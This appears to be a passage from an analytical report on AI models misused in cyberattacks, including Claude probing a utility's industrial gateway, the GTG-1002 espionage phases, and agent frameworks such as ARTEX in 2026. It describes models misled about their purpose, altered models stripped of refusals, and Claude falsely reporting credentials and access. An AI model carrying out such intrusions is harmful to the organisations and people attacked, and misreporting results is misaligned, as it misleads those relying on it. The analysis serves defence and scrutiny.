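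Claude thus did the work of an experienced intruder for someone who, as far as Dragos could tell, knew nothing useful about industrial systems. Recognising the gateway was probably not difficult, since it was a commercial product with public documentation and a web search for its name would have shown what it did. But the attacker would first have had to notice the name and wonder about it. A model processes the dull entries on the list as readily as the interesting ones, and it can draw on some information about nearly every product there.

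Claude then analysed the login page, which asked for a single password, and identified password guessing as the most promising way in. It consulted the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated attempts, all of which failed. The attacker gave up on the gateway and went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached any control system or gained a view of the utility's industrial operations.

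The utility kept the attacker out only at this one point. The attacker had already broken into its office network and, according to SOCRadar's table, obtained about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids. The attacker may have got no further simply because the right password was missing from Claude's list. If the utility had kept the manufacturer's default password, the attacker would probably have got in using the same model and the same plan.

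Dragos writes that AI helped the attacker develop a "viable access pathway" to the industrial systems, but "viable" is too strong because every attempt to use that route failed. Claude's assessment that the login page was promising was reasonable given the information it had, but the outcome did not support it.

### What one failed attempt can prove

Dragos concludes that current AI models give attackers no new capabilities against industrial systems, but help them work faster and make such systems more visible to intruders already in the office network. WaterISAC, the American water sector's security body, agrees in its notice *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that such attacks are "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated". The notice relies on Dragos for its facts, so its agreement adds no further evidence.

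The claim about visibility is well supported, because a single case is enough to show that something is possible. In this case, a general-purpose model found an industrial gateway in a real victim's network and explained its importance to an attacker who had not been looking for it. The only real doubt is whether the attacker had mentioned industrial systems in a conversation that Gambit did not recover.

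Password guessing is a well-known technique, but Dragos also writes that the attacker had no meaningful knowledge of OT and that the AI provided it. The attempt on the gateway was therefore new for this attacker, who gained some depth but did not get past the login page.

The Monterrey case gives much less support to the claim that AI offers nothing new against industrial equipment, because Claude never reached the equipment. Had it logged in, it would have needed to work out which readings belonged to which pumps, what it could change, and what would happen if it did. Specialised knowledge matters most at these steps, and the case does not show how well a model performs them. Dragos also bases its broader view on other investigations, but these too can show only what attackers have done so far.

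We also can't estimate from the failed logins how often such an attempt would succeed. Even if nineteen out of twenty worked, Monterrey could be the one that failed. Claude tried many passwords, but they were all guesses at the same password on the same page, so they count as one trial. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need data on attempts against many utilities with different defences, or repeated runs in a cyber range. The models used at Monterrey also date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

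Far more attackers know how to break into office networks than know anything about industrial systems. Dragos worries most that more of them will try to reach industrial systems if models point out the gateways. This seems right, but it leaves out motive. The Monterrey attacker wanted identities and documents, and dropped the gateway after two rounds of guessing. Someone who wanted to extort money from a utility would have had more reason to persist.

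In September 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a later campaign by other intruders that had affected Mexican ministries, a transport organisation, and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. Unit 42 connects it with the campaign that CloudSEK had studied. During one intrusion in April, the attackers repeatedly failed to copy a network's stored passwords and worked through a series of numbered scripts until they found a way. Unit 42 interprets this trial and error as a sign of AI use. People also work that way, but the interpretation is more likely to be right because the attackers had a chat interface for AI models running on their own server, which they too had left open to the internet. Unit 42 describes data theft and mentions no attempt on industrial equipment, so the campaign shows continuing interest in water utilities but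 doesn't show that AI is leading intruders to target that equipment.

Dragos advises utilities to monitor their industrial networks, a service it sells, and not to rely on prevention alone. This may be good advice, since a utility that notices two rounds of password guessing can respond before a third. But prevention worked at Monterrey, because Claude could not guess the password.

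## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in which AI directed ordinary hacking tools

The attacker in Mexico gave Claude Code a new instruction after about every five commands. Some months earlier, a group of spies had used the same program with much less supervision. Anthropic detected their campaign in mid-September 2025, named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, among roughly 30 organisations in several countries.

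Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, put the number at "as many as four" in The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025). Some victims lost sensitive information. The US government was not among the victims, but Anthropic would not say whether the group had tried to breach it. Early coverage sometimes confused targets with victims. For example, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

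Outsiders found the FortiGate and Mexican attackers' files on open servers, but most of the evidence on GTG-1002 is the record of its use of Claude, which only Anthropic holds. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath in December 2025 that the company noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said an automated system flagged the activity, and investigators then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and notifying the affected organisations.

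Anthropic says it has high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are easy to fake, so the overlap in infrastructure is stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published the details. China's Foreign Ministry replied that the company was making accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

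Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would choose a closely watched American model when they could run their own. She suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted Washington to notice. Graham gave the House Committee on Homeland Security a simpler explanation, that Claude was probably better than the alternatives at programming and at working as an agent.

### Six phases and the approvals between them

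Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, human operators chose the targets and entered them into the group's own framework for running attacks with Claude. They also misrepresented their purpose to Claude, which had almost no part in this phase.

In the second phase, Claude examined many targets in parallel and kept a separate record for each. It catalogued hundreds of services and looked for vulnerabilities with hardly any guidance. In one successful intrusion, it mapped the victim's entire internal network and picked out the valuable systems, such as databases. Klein said Claude would send the operator a list of its findings and wait for a person to review it before continuing.

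The third phase was the break-in. In Anthropic's example, Claude found a server with a well-known type of vulnerability, which lets outsiders trick a server into sending requests on their behalf. Claude researched how to exploit the flaw, wrote an exploit, tested it and reported the result. A person reviewed the report and approved the attack. Claude then used the exploit to get in and began exploring the internal services.

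Claude had to try some form of the exploit on the victim's server to find out whether it worked, and it did so before anyone approved "exploitation". By the time a person decided whether to enter the server, the victim could already have noticed the attempt.

In the fourth phase, Claude collected credentials inside the network, tested them on other systems and worked out what each one gave access to. Humans reviewed the credentials and had to authorise their use for lateral movement, especially into the most sensitive systems. Claude handled the rest of the lateral movement, including choosing where to try next.

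Claude had the most freedom in the fifth phase, the theft of data. In a second example, it logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account details and password hashes, and identified the most powerful accounts. It then created a new account so the group could return, downloaded the results, sorted them by intelligence value and wrote a summary. A person reviewed the findings only at the end and approved what the group would take.

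By then the hidden account existed and Claude had downloaded the data to a "local system", which Anthropic doesn't describe. If this was one of the attackers' machines, the data had already left the victim's network, and the humans were only approving what to keep. Anthropic does say that humans decided the "scope and retention" of stolen data.

The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside all the others. Claude recorded the services, credentials and stolen data in structured files, so that operators could resume after a break or hand over to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the first team had got what it wanted. Criminal groups also hand over access, as the Mandiant figures showed, but a team that takes over a spying operation may stay in the network for months and needs much better notes.

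In a summary published with its report, Anthropic estimates that humans had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions per target. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the person would typically tell Claude to continue or stop, or ask whether it was sure.

Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at these points. The published facts don't quite support this. The framework waited for a person, but a programmer could have removed the wait, and nobody outside the group knows how well Claude would have done without it. The operators had good reasons to keep control even over a perfect model, since a clumsy break-in at a foreign ministry can cause a diplomatic incident. In the later operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, although the models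 had improved. This suggests that attackers choose to keep at least these two tasks for themselves.

### Ordinary tools in a custom framework

The group wrote very little malware. Anthropic found that the group relied overwhelmingly on widely available tools: network scanners, password crackers, programs for attacking databases and programs for analysing software. The group's own code connected these tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a model operate other software.

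The exploits were also mostly unremarkable. Claude wrote some code for particular victims, as in the example of the tricked server, but Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. A new exploit written for one server can still follow a method that any trained tester knows. Anthropic doesn't say whether the flaws Claude found had already been documented, so we cannot tell whether any of them was a zero-day.

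Anthropic concludes that attackers' abilities increasingly come from the "orchestration of commodity resources rather than technical innovation". It expects such attacks to spread quickly because anyone can download the tools. Klein's description of the work makes this rapid spread less certain. He told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the operation, and that humans did it. They had to write scripts, set up servers, make the tools work together and ensure that every step ran in the right order. The FortiGate attacker, who could not repair a failed exploit, might have found this difficult, although they did build a simpler system within eight weeks.

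But once someone has built a framework, other attackers can reuse it. CyberStrikeAI, a free orchestration platform found on a server linked to the FortiGate campaign, appeared in the same month as Anthropic's report. An attacker who can download both the framework and the tools doesn't need people to build the framework, which was the hardest part for GTG-1002, but still needs someone who can judge the results.

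It is less clear how much of the orchestration Claude did. Anthropic writes that Claude broke complex attacks down into tasks for other instances of itself. But it also describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside a larger system, whose logic kept track of the attack, moved it from phase to phase and combined the results. On the second description, ordinary software written by people made some of the orchestration decisions. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the larger system may have fixed the order of the phases while Claude decided what to do within each one.

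The published examples fit that reading. Nobody could have specified in advance which of a victim's several hundred services deserved attention, or which stolen password would open which database. A fixed script would have had to try everything or stop for a human to decide. The language model made these small choices repeatedly across some 30 targets, which scanners and scripts could not have done.

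### What the 80–90 per cent measures

The campaign's most quoted figure is that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic's full report applies it to "tactical" work and puts the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of total effort. The shorter summary applies it to the whole campaign, and Graham's written testimony applies it to the number of tasks. These are different quantities. If humans do 15 of a campaign's 100 tasks, those 15 may still take half the effort.

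Anthropic says it reached the figure by analysing the operation's pace, volume of requests and patterns of activity. It did not publish a count of tasks or a method of weighing them, so nobody else can repeat the calculation.

The times given for the two examples allow a rough check. Finding the vulnerable server, breaking in and looking around took Claude one to four hours and the human operator two to ten minutes. The human share of the total time was therefore between just under 1 per cent (two minutes to Claude's four hours) and about 14 per cent (ten minutes to Claude's one hour). In the database example, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes, which also gives a range of about 1 to 14 per cent.

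Those ranges pair the shortest human review with the longest model run, and the longest review with the shortest run. If longer runs also needed longer reviews, the human share was 3 to 5 per cent in both examples, well below the 10 to 20 per cent that Anthropic gives for human effort. Either Anthropic's figure isn't a share of time, or it includes human work that the examples leave out.

Even an exact share of time would not measure skill or importance. Suppose a criminal runs an ordinary scanner against the furniture wholesaler for three hours, then spends five minutes choosing which login page to attack. The scanner accounts for 97 per cent of the time, but not for 97 per cent of what made the attack work. Claude must also have spent some of its hours waiting for scanners and password crackers to finish. The operator's few minutes may have drawn on years of experience, because judging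 whether an exploit report is believable takes much more knowledge than clicking "approve".

Claude's part still took skill. It wrote a working exploit for an unfamiliar server and recognised which tables in a database were worth stealing. The percentage doesn't measure how the difficult work was divided.

It also leaves out a lot of human work. The people who built the framework did their work before the campaign began, and the examples start only after somebody had chosen the target. Any analysts who later read the stolen documents don't appear in Claude's logs either. Counting only the tactical work is reasonable for studying what happens during an intrusion, but it understates how much of the whole operation people carried out.

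Graham also gave Congress a "preliminary estimate" that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator, and Klein gave CyberScoop a similar number. This may not be separate evidence from the 80 to 90 per cent figure, since one operator to a team of ten implies a human share of about 10 per cent, and Graham offered both figures to illustrate the same point. Nobody tested the estimate against a real ten-person team. A professional group could presumably have done each step by hand, so the gain was probably in speed and in the number of targets it could handle at once, with little added depth.

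Anthropic treats the speed of the operation as proof that the model worked on its own. The summary first put the peak at "thousands of requests per second". A day later, on 14 November, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The corrected rate is lower by a factor of hundreds or more, but it still shows that software was sending the requests, since no person can type several per second. A rigid script could have sent them just as fast, so the examples of Claude choosing its own next step are better evidence of autonomy than the speed.

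### Passwords that did not work

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. Anthropic reports that Claude claimed to have credentials that turned out not to work, and presented public information as critical discoveries. According to Klein, it sometimes said it had entered an internal system when it hadn't. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

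Some errors are a more serious obstacle than others. A false password is easy to detect, because software can test it with a single login attempt, and a false claim of access is not much harder to detect. Noticing that a supposedly secret document is already on the company's website takes far more work, since somebody has to know the subject or go and look. Anthropic doesn't mention what may be the worst error, which is Claude wrongly reporting that a system held nothing of interest. The operators would have had little reason to check such a report.

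False results can also be passed on to other attackers, because Claude wrote the notes that other operators, and perhaps other teams, used to continue the work. If six of the forty passwords on a list were made up, for example, an operator who tried them would lose some time and might set off alarms.

Anthropic gives no error rate, and its two statements about checking are hard to reconcile. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that operators had to spend more time "carefully validating all claimed results". In the published examples, they spent two to twenty minutes reviewing hours of work. Perhaps the examples were runs that went well, or the times cover only the approvals. The operators may also have checked less carefully than Anthropic assumes and discovered mistakes when the next step failed.

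This limit is specific to the models available in September 2025. A model that invented fewer credentials, or tested each one before reporting it, would need much less checking, even if it were no better at hacking.

### What the critics disputed

Many security researchers reacted to Anthropic's report with disbelief. Their most common complaint was that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as server addresses and digital fingerprints of files, that defenders use to search their networks for the same attacker. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont said that defenders could do nothing with the report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that a specialist who writes as djnn complained that hardly any of the information was verifiable. Anthropic had not named any of the tools. By contrast, the security company Volexity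 had published technical traces a month earlier when it described another group, apparently Chinese, that used language models.

Anthropic also did not answer journalists' requests for technical information, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements. Graham repeated this under oath and said that the recipients included other leading AI developers.

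If the sworn testimony is true, the reply answers the charge that Anthropic had nothing to show. It doesn't help companies outside those circles find out whether they were victims. The public also still has to rely on Anthropic's word, because none of the recipients has confirmed the findings in these accounts. The campaign's entry in MITRE ATT&CK lists more than two dozen techniques, but MITRE took them from Anthropic's report, so the entry isn't independent confirmation.

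Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic had said much the same about the tools, so the two disagree about what that implies. An existing alarm that detects a scanner run by a person should also detect the same scanner run by Claude. But defenders still have to respond to the alarm, and they have less time when an attacker works on many targets at once and reads the results as they arrive. The successful intrusions show that ordinary tools were enough against some important organisations, but attackers had broken into such organisations with the same tools long before, so the intrusions don't show that AI was the reason.

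Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, raised this point most clearly. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but wrote that we still don't know "which tasks were truly accelerated by AI" and which ones standard tools could have done. She also asked how often humans had to step in and how reliable the model's results were. The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures the share of the work AI did, so we can't use it to tell how the work would have gone without AI.

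Other criticisms of the percentage misread it. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he doubted that models would give these attackers what they wanted "90% of the time" when other users have so much trouble. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeats his remark. Anthropic never claimed that Claude complied or succeeded that often. A model can do 90 per cent of the work in a campaign even if most of the campaign fails, as most of this one did.

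GTG-1002 succeeded against four of roughly 30 targets, or about 13 per cent. It is unclear whether that rate is poor, because nobody knows how human spies would have done against the same targets. The FortiGate attacker got into hundreds of networks by taking whatever was easy, whereas GTG-1002 went after organisations chosen for their value. Anthropic also cut the campaign short, so some of the failures may have been unfinished attempts. A spy may also be content with one good source inside a technology company, even if 26 other attempts fail.

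Some critics suspected a commercial or political motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulators would stamp out open-source models, which Meta released and Anthropic did not. Anthropic used the espionage campaign to argue for new policies. Graham's opening statement to Congress called for government testing of models, more sharing of information about threats and better AI tools for defenders. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. None of these measures would ban open models, though the chip controls would hold back some of Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

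Anthropic has since changed how it reports. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company's September 2026 threat report includes indicators of compromise and detailed analyses of several campaigns, and that security experts have largely applauded it. The report covers activity from December 2025 onwards, so it does not help settle the argument about GTG-1002.

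## Operations run by teams of AI agents in 2026

GTG-1002's way of working soon spread beyond state spies. In the cases behind its September 2026 report, Anthropic found it in every class of attacker, from intelligence services to criminals and lone activists. The cases were hand-picked, so they show only that at least one attacker in each class now works this way.

In these operations, a lead agent typically divides the work among subagents, many of which run at the same time. One reason to divide the work is that a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that has just read ten thousand lines about a mail server has less room for anything else.

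Several free platforms provide this arrangement. A developer published one of them, ARTEX, in July 2026 for authorised security tests and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but others had already copied it. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) cites researchers who had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet by early November. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that attackers had probably used about 1,000 servers for such attacks since October. These counts are at best a rough guide to the number of attackers, because one attacker can run several servers and some control panels may belong to legitimate testers. Counts of victims are more informative. Arghire's *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (2026) reports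 that attackers used Cairn, a similar platform, to hack more than 100 organisations, and that at least three groups had abused it.

### A Russian spying operation with more than 20 targets

Anthropic calls one of the state groups GTG-20006. At least one operator speaks Russian, and the company's attribution agrees with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a long-established Russian state hacking group. GTG-20006 targeted ministries, embassies, military bodies, think tanks and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in drones.

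Anthropic counts more than 20 target organisations, including some identified from the group's plans and reconnaissance. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" these organisations. Early coverage of GTG-1002 similarly described targets as victims.

The confirmed thefts are still serious. The group took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied the parts. It took more than 300,000 identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also broke into at least three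 firms that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, which gave it a way to reach particular guests.

Much of the routine work ran continuously. Agents set up phishing infrastructure, sent the messages and watched for victims who fell for them. They also sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. According to Anthropic, the human stepped in mainly to revise the written instructions behind these workflows. Inside victims' networks, however, Claude ran commands and moved between machines "under the actor's direction", so a person was probably much more involved there.

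GTG-20006 also automated the reworking of malware that security products had detected. Once a security company can recognise a program, all its customers can block it, and the attacker normally has to pay a skilled programmer to change it. If agents make the change, the attacker pays only for computing time. The security company still has to find the new version, analyse it and send out an update that doesn't block harmless software.

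Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". It says attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory", but gives no figure for how often the reworked programs evaded detection. The argument applies only to products that recognise the malware itself. Copying a whole mailbox leaves much the same trace in the mail provider's logs, however often attackers have rewritten the program that stole the password.

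If the link to Midnight Blizzard is right, the group was breaking into governments long before it used Claude. In that case, AI probably helped it work faster and with fewer people, but added little to its technical skill.

### ShinyHunters and the three-hour takeover

Anthropic uses the name GTG-50014 for several clusters of criminals whom it suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data in bulk and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. The suspected affiliates seem to have had their own tools and habits, but they followed the same general plan.

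In one intrusion, the attackers started with a single stolen developer token, a string of characters that lets a program log in without a password. About three hours later they had full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems. At a company that sells business software, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Another affiliate broke into an online software provider, stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, and copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all the work, according to Anthropic.

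Nobody has timed the same thefts without AI, and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. A script can copy 2,100 tokens in minutes once somebody knows where they are, so most of the 34 hours presumably went into learning how an unfamiliar company had arranged its systems. The affiliates relied on Claude most for this work. They gave it a general goal, such as finding out what a credential gave access to, and it explored, wrote scripts and tried again until it had finished.

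The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records, though Anthropic does not say that they copied all of them. Some of the scale comes from the victims' line of business, since breaking into a company that stores data for 200 others can give a thief access to data from all 200, with or without AI.

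Most of the intrusions began with compromised credentials, which some affiliates collected in bulk. One French speaker used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. These credentials and a second stream of tokens for GitHub, where programmers store code, provided access in most of the confirmed breaches linked to that person. The search used an off-the-shelf tool, so collecting the credentials may have required little help from a language model.

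The affiliates also stole AI keys, which customers' programs use to access a model. Any use of a key is billed to the customer. The affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks, and in that time they attacked other organisations and compromised a French retail chain.

### Written records and standing instructions

A language model retains no information between sessions unless software supplies the earlier text, so agents that work for days need written records. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group in the same report, saved target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each attack and standing instructions. Agents in a new session could use these records to resume a campaign, and some of the group's research ran while the group's members were away. The ShinyHunters affiliates kept a separate store of stolen material for each victim and a collection of working keys.

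With such records, one person can supervise many attacks without remembering where each one stands. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises the security company CrowdStrike's account of an operator with links to China who directed ARTEX agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October. The agents shared what they had learned and changed course when something blocked them. In one intrusion, planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens (fragments of words). Much of that input was presumably the same notes, which the agents reread at every step.

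Besides choosing targets and reviewing stolen data, people now had to write the agents' standing instructions, and a bad instruction could spoil an operation. *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026 by Acronis, which sells backup and security software, describes twelve agents run by a single operator in Taiwan. The agents had a great deal of freedom and were told not to bother the operator. They passed over a Honduran military base, a potentially valuable target, because they judged it to be outside their assignment. If they had been allowed to ask, the operator might have told them to include it.

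BOSSAI targeted hundreds of organisations in eleven countries, including banks, universities, military systems and emergency services. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency-service providers, from which the operator took medical and personal data. The theft is serious for the patients, but it is a small result given the number of organisations targeted.

The operator's main problem was the models. Commercial ones helped build the infrastructure but refused every request to find or exploit a vulnerability. Chinese models also refused, and their replies included lectures on the law. The operator then used local hardware to run altered models that did not refuse. These were less capable and short of computing power, and they produced false results and more output than one person could read. This fits complaints that Check Point Research had found on criminal forums earlier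 in the year.

Acronis presents the case as showing how effectively one person can work with agents, but its findings support the opposite view at least as well. The arrangement of agents may not have been at fault, since the same twelve agents might have broken into many more organisations with a better model.

### What the software was built to do, and what it did

CyberStrikeAI, the free platform that Team Cymru found on a server linked to the FortiGate campaign, appeared again in October 2026. TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, had examined a server on which the platform divided its work among 44 agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes a workflow that ran from the first scan to data theft and a written report.

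TrendAI says at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan, were "subjected to validation activity" by the platform. Validation means checking whether a suspected weakness is real, which can involve using the weakness but need not lead to any theft. The server held a report on each organisation, all in the same format and with an index of the evidence. These reports show that the platform completed its routine, but not how far it got into anyone's network.

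TrendAI compared this server with two others where AI had a smaller role. On one, a person led the attacks and used a model to plan them and write tools. In a 24-day campaign in August and September, this attacker got into a mapping server that still had its default password and stole land and business records, Windows credentials and email. The other belonged to an experienced attacker who had run at least six campaigns since January and seems to have used AI only to develop tools and scripts. The clearest theft of the three therefore came from an attack led by a person. Three servers are too few to establish a general rule, but Anthropic had also found that more AI autonomy did not reliably mean more harm.

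Google made a stronger claim on 16 November in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026). *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived." Google's main example is exploit_agent, a program that its researchers found on an open server. It was designed to study the fixes that software makers publish, work out which vulnerability each one repairs, write an exploit and attack systems that had not yet installed the fix, without a person having to approve the steps.

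There is some evidence that exploit_agent worked. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) quotes Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's authors, who called exploit_agent the first example Google had identified of an attacker using models for the whole sequence, from finding the vulnerability to gaining unauthorised access. The server also held data stolen from victims, though part of it may have come from other attack tools on the server, including some for guessing passwords. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into, and it noted that some AI-generated exploits fail.

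"No human input" is also an exaggeration. The operator seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, a preference that probably came from a person.

The operations described in the same report had very different levels of success. One tool, based on the public platform PentAGI, had scanned organisations across Asia for weaknesses, which falls well short of breaking into them. In August, attackers compromised customers of PaperCut, an Australian maker of print-management software. They had used models to test known vulnerabilities and compile lists of targets, and their campaign targeted hundreds of organisations.

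### Does speed matter more than new exploits?

Anthropic sees a greater risk in attackers using fewer resources to work faster at every stage and reach more systems than in AI writing exploits in large numbers. It accepts that the second is a danger, but thinks many commentators concentrate too much on it.

How these attackers got in mostly supports that view. The ShinyHunters affiliates usually began with compromised credentials. GTG-20006 relied mainly on phishing, and robbed the North African authority after stealing credentials for its remote-access system. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026) concludes that attackers in Japan still enter through old, exposed systems and faulty settings. TrendAI says AI has given them a larger workforce, but the work "still consists of looking for unlocked doors". John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, likewise said that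 attackers were mostly going after "known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale. The agreement between these companies carries some weight because they did not all draw on the same evidence.

Speed may be the weakest part of Anthropic's argument. Victims often take a week or two to notice an intruder, as Mandiant's figures showed, and they lose the same files whether the theft takes three hours or three days. Speed matters more where somebody is watching for intruders. The FBI warns that ARTEX is noisy and may set off alarms, but that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, leaving defenders little time to react. Where nobody is watching, it matters more that the attacker can move on to the next victim sooner or attack several at once.

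Some evidence fits Anthropic's argument less well. Amazon studied a campaign that began on 8 September 2026, in which an operator with links to China used agents to target universities in East Asia. Zorz (2026) reports in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* that the operator supplied only a list of addresses and the goal of gaining control of a machine.

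At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours attacking a single server and more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords on other systems, all without success. They then found a zero-day vulnerability in a free program for working with medical images. About 11 minutes after they began to examine how the program worked, they could write files to the server. Amazon believes that the attacker used the same vulnerability to get into a second university, where a person then told the agents which machines to attack.

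The agents needed the new exploit in this case, since almost a day of fast, varied work had achieved nothing without it. They found the vulnerability only because they kept going, whereas a human intruder would probably have left for an easier target after a few hours, as the FortiGate attacker usually did. The exploit resulted from the same fast, sustained automated work that worries Anthropic, so it is hard to treat speed and new exploits as separate dangers. The flaw was of a familiar type and in a specialised program, so the case is poor evidence of what the agents could do against hardened, widely used software.

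exploit_agent blurs the distinction from the other side. It goes after known vulnerabilities, but it has to write a new exploit for each one. Many organisations take weeks to install a fix, and some were safe for part of that time simply because nobody had yet written a usable exploit. If a program can write one soon after a fix appears, the fix itself creates a new unlocked door for everyone who is slow to install it.

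Many of the weaknesses that the FBI lists for ARTEX are mistakes in an organisation's own web pages, such as a supplier portal or an old staff application that fails to check who is asking. They are neither known vulnerabilities nor zero-days in the usual sense. These types of mistake are decades old, but no public list contains the individual cases, so somebody has to find each one. Few skilled attackers would have spent an afternoon on the supplier portal of a furniture wholesaler. An agent can do this work cheaply, so attackers who rely on known types of weakness can reach far more victims than before.

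The ShinyHunters case that affected the most organisations also began without a stolen credential. An affiliate used a vulnerability to break into an online software company, and eventually took data from thousands of its customers. Even there, Anthropic says Claude helped mostly after the break-in. Claude worked out how the company's interfaces handled logins and data, and built tools to copy the data in bulk. For this group at least, Anthropic's claim that AI helps across the whole attack is well supported.

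The need for stolen credentials limits attackers less than it may seem, because agents also steal them. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes one such theft by a criminal's team of agents. Each login can lead to a system that holds more, so an attacker who starts with one may soon have many. A company that changes its own passwords can't make its suppliers do the same. The FBI says attackers in one ARTEX campaign compromised customers of a cloud backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 further organisations' accounts.

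Ordinary defences still stopped some of the agents. The FBI reports that security software blocked several of ARTEX's attempts at lateral movement towards the servers that control a network, and the agents in CrowdStrike's case avoided machines that had such protection. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 6 December that officials had tied ARTEX to breaches at both agencies. Large agencies have neglected systems as well as hardened ones, so we can't judge how good the defences were from the agencies' names alone. Most of the attackers' ARTEX installations that researchers analysed ran on Chinese models, mainly the cheap Flash versions of DeepSeek, so their failures in the autumn of 2026 are little evidence of what the strongest models could have done.

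## What the holders of 832 banned accounts used Claude for

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts is a better guide to what attackers usually want from a model than the agent operations of 2026, which became public because investigators thought them remarkable. Anthropic banned the accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity, after automated safeguards or its investigators identified them. The study leaves out banned accounts with too little detail to classify.

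For each account, Guru and colleagues took a summary of what the user had done with Claude, picked out the attack techniques in it, and matched each one to an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This gave them 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics then in the catalogue.

The study seems to have counted each technique once per account, since its "observations" average just under 17 per account and the median account used 16 different techniques. If so, someone who asked for help with phishing on one afternoon would count as much as someone who asked every day for a month.

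### Many toolmakers, few intruders

Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69 per cent) used Claude to "develop capabilities", ATT&CK's term for making tools before an attack, and 560 of those used it to write malware. About 84 per cent wanted help hiding from security products or disabling them. Only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) used Claude for lateral movement, and techniques for attacking Active Directory or cloud systems were also rarer than in real intrusions.

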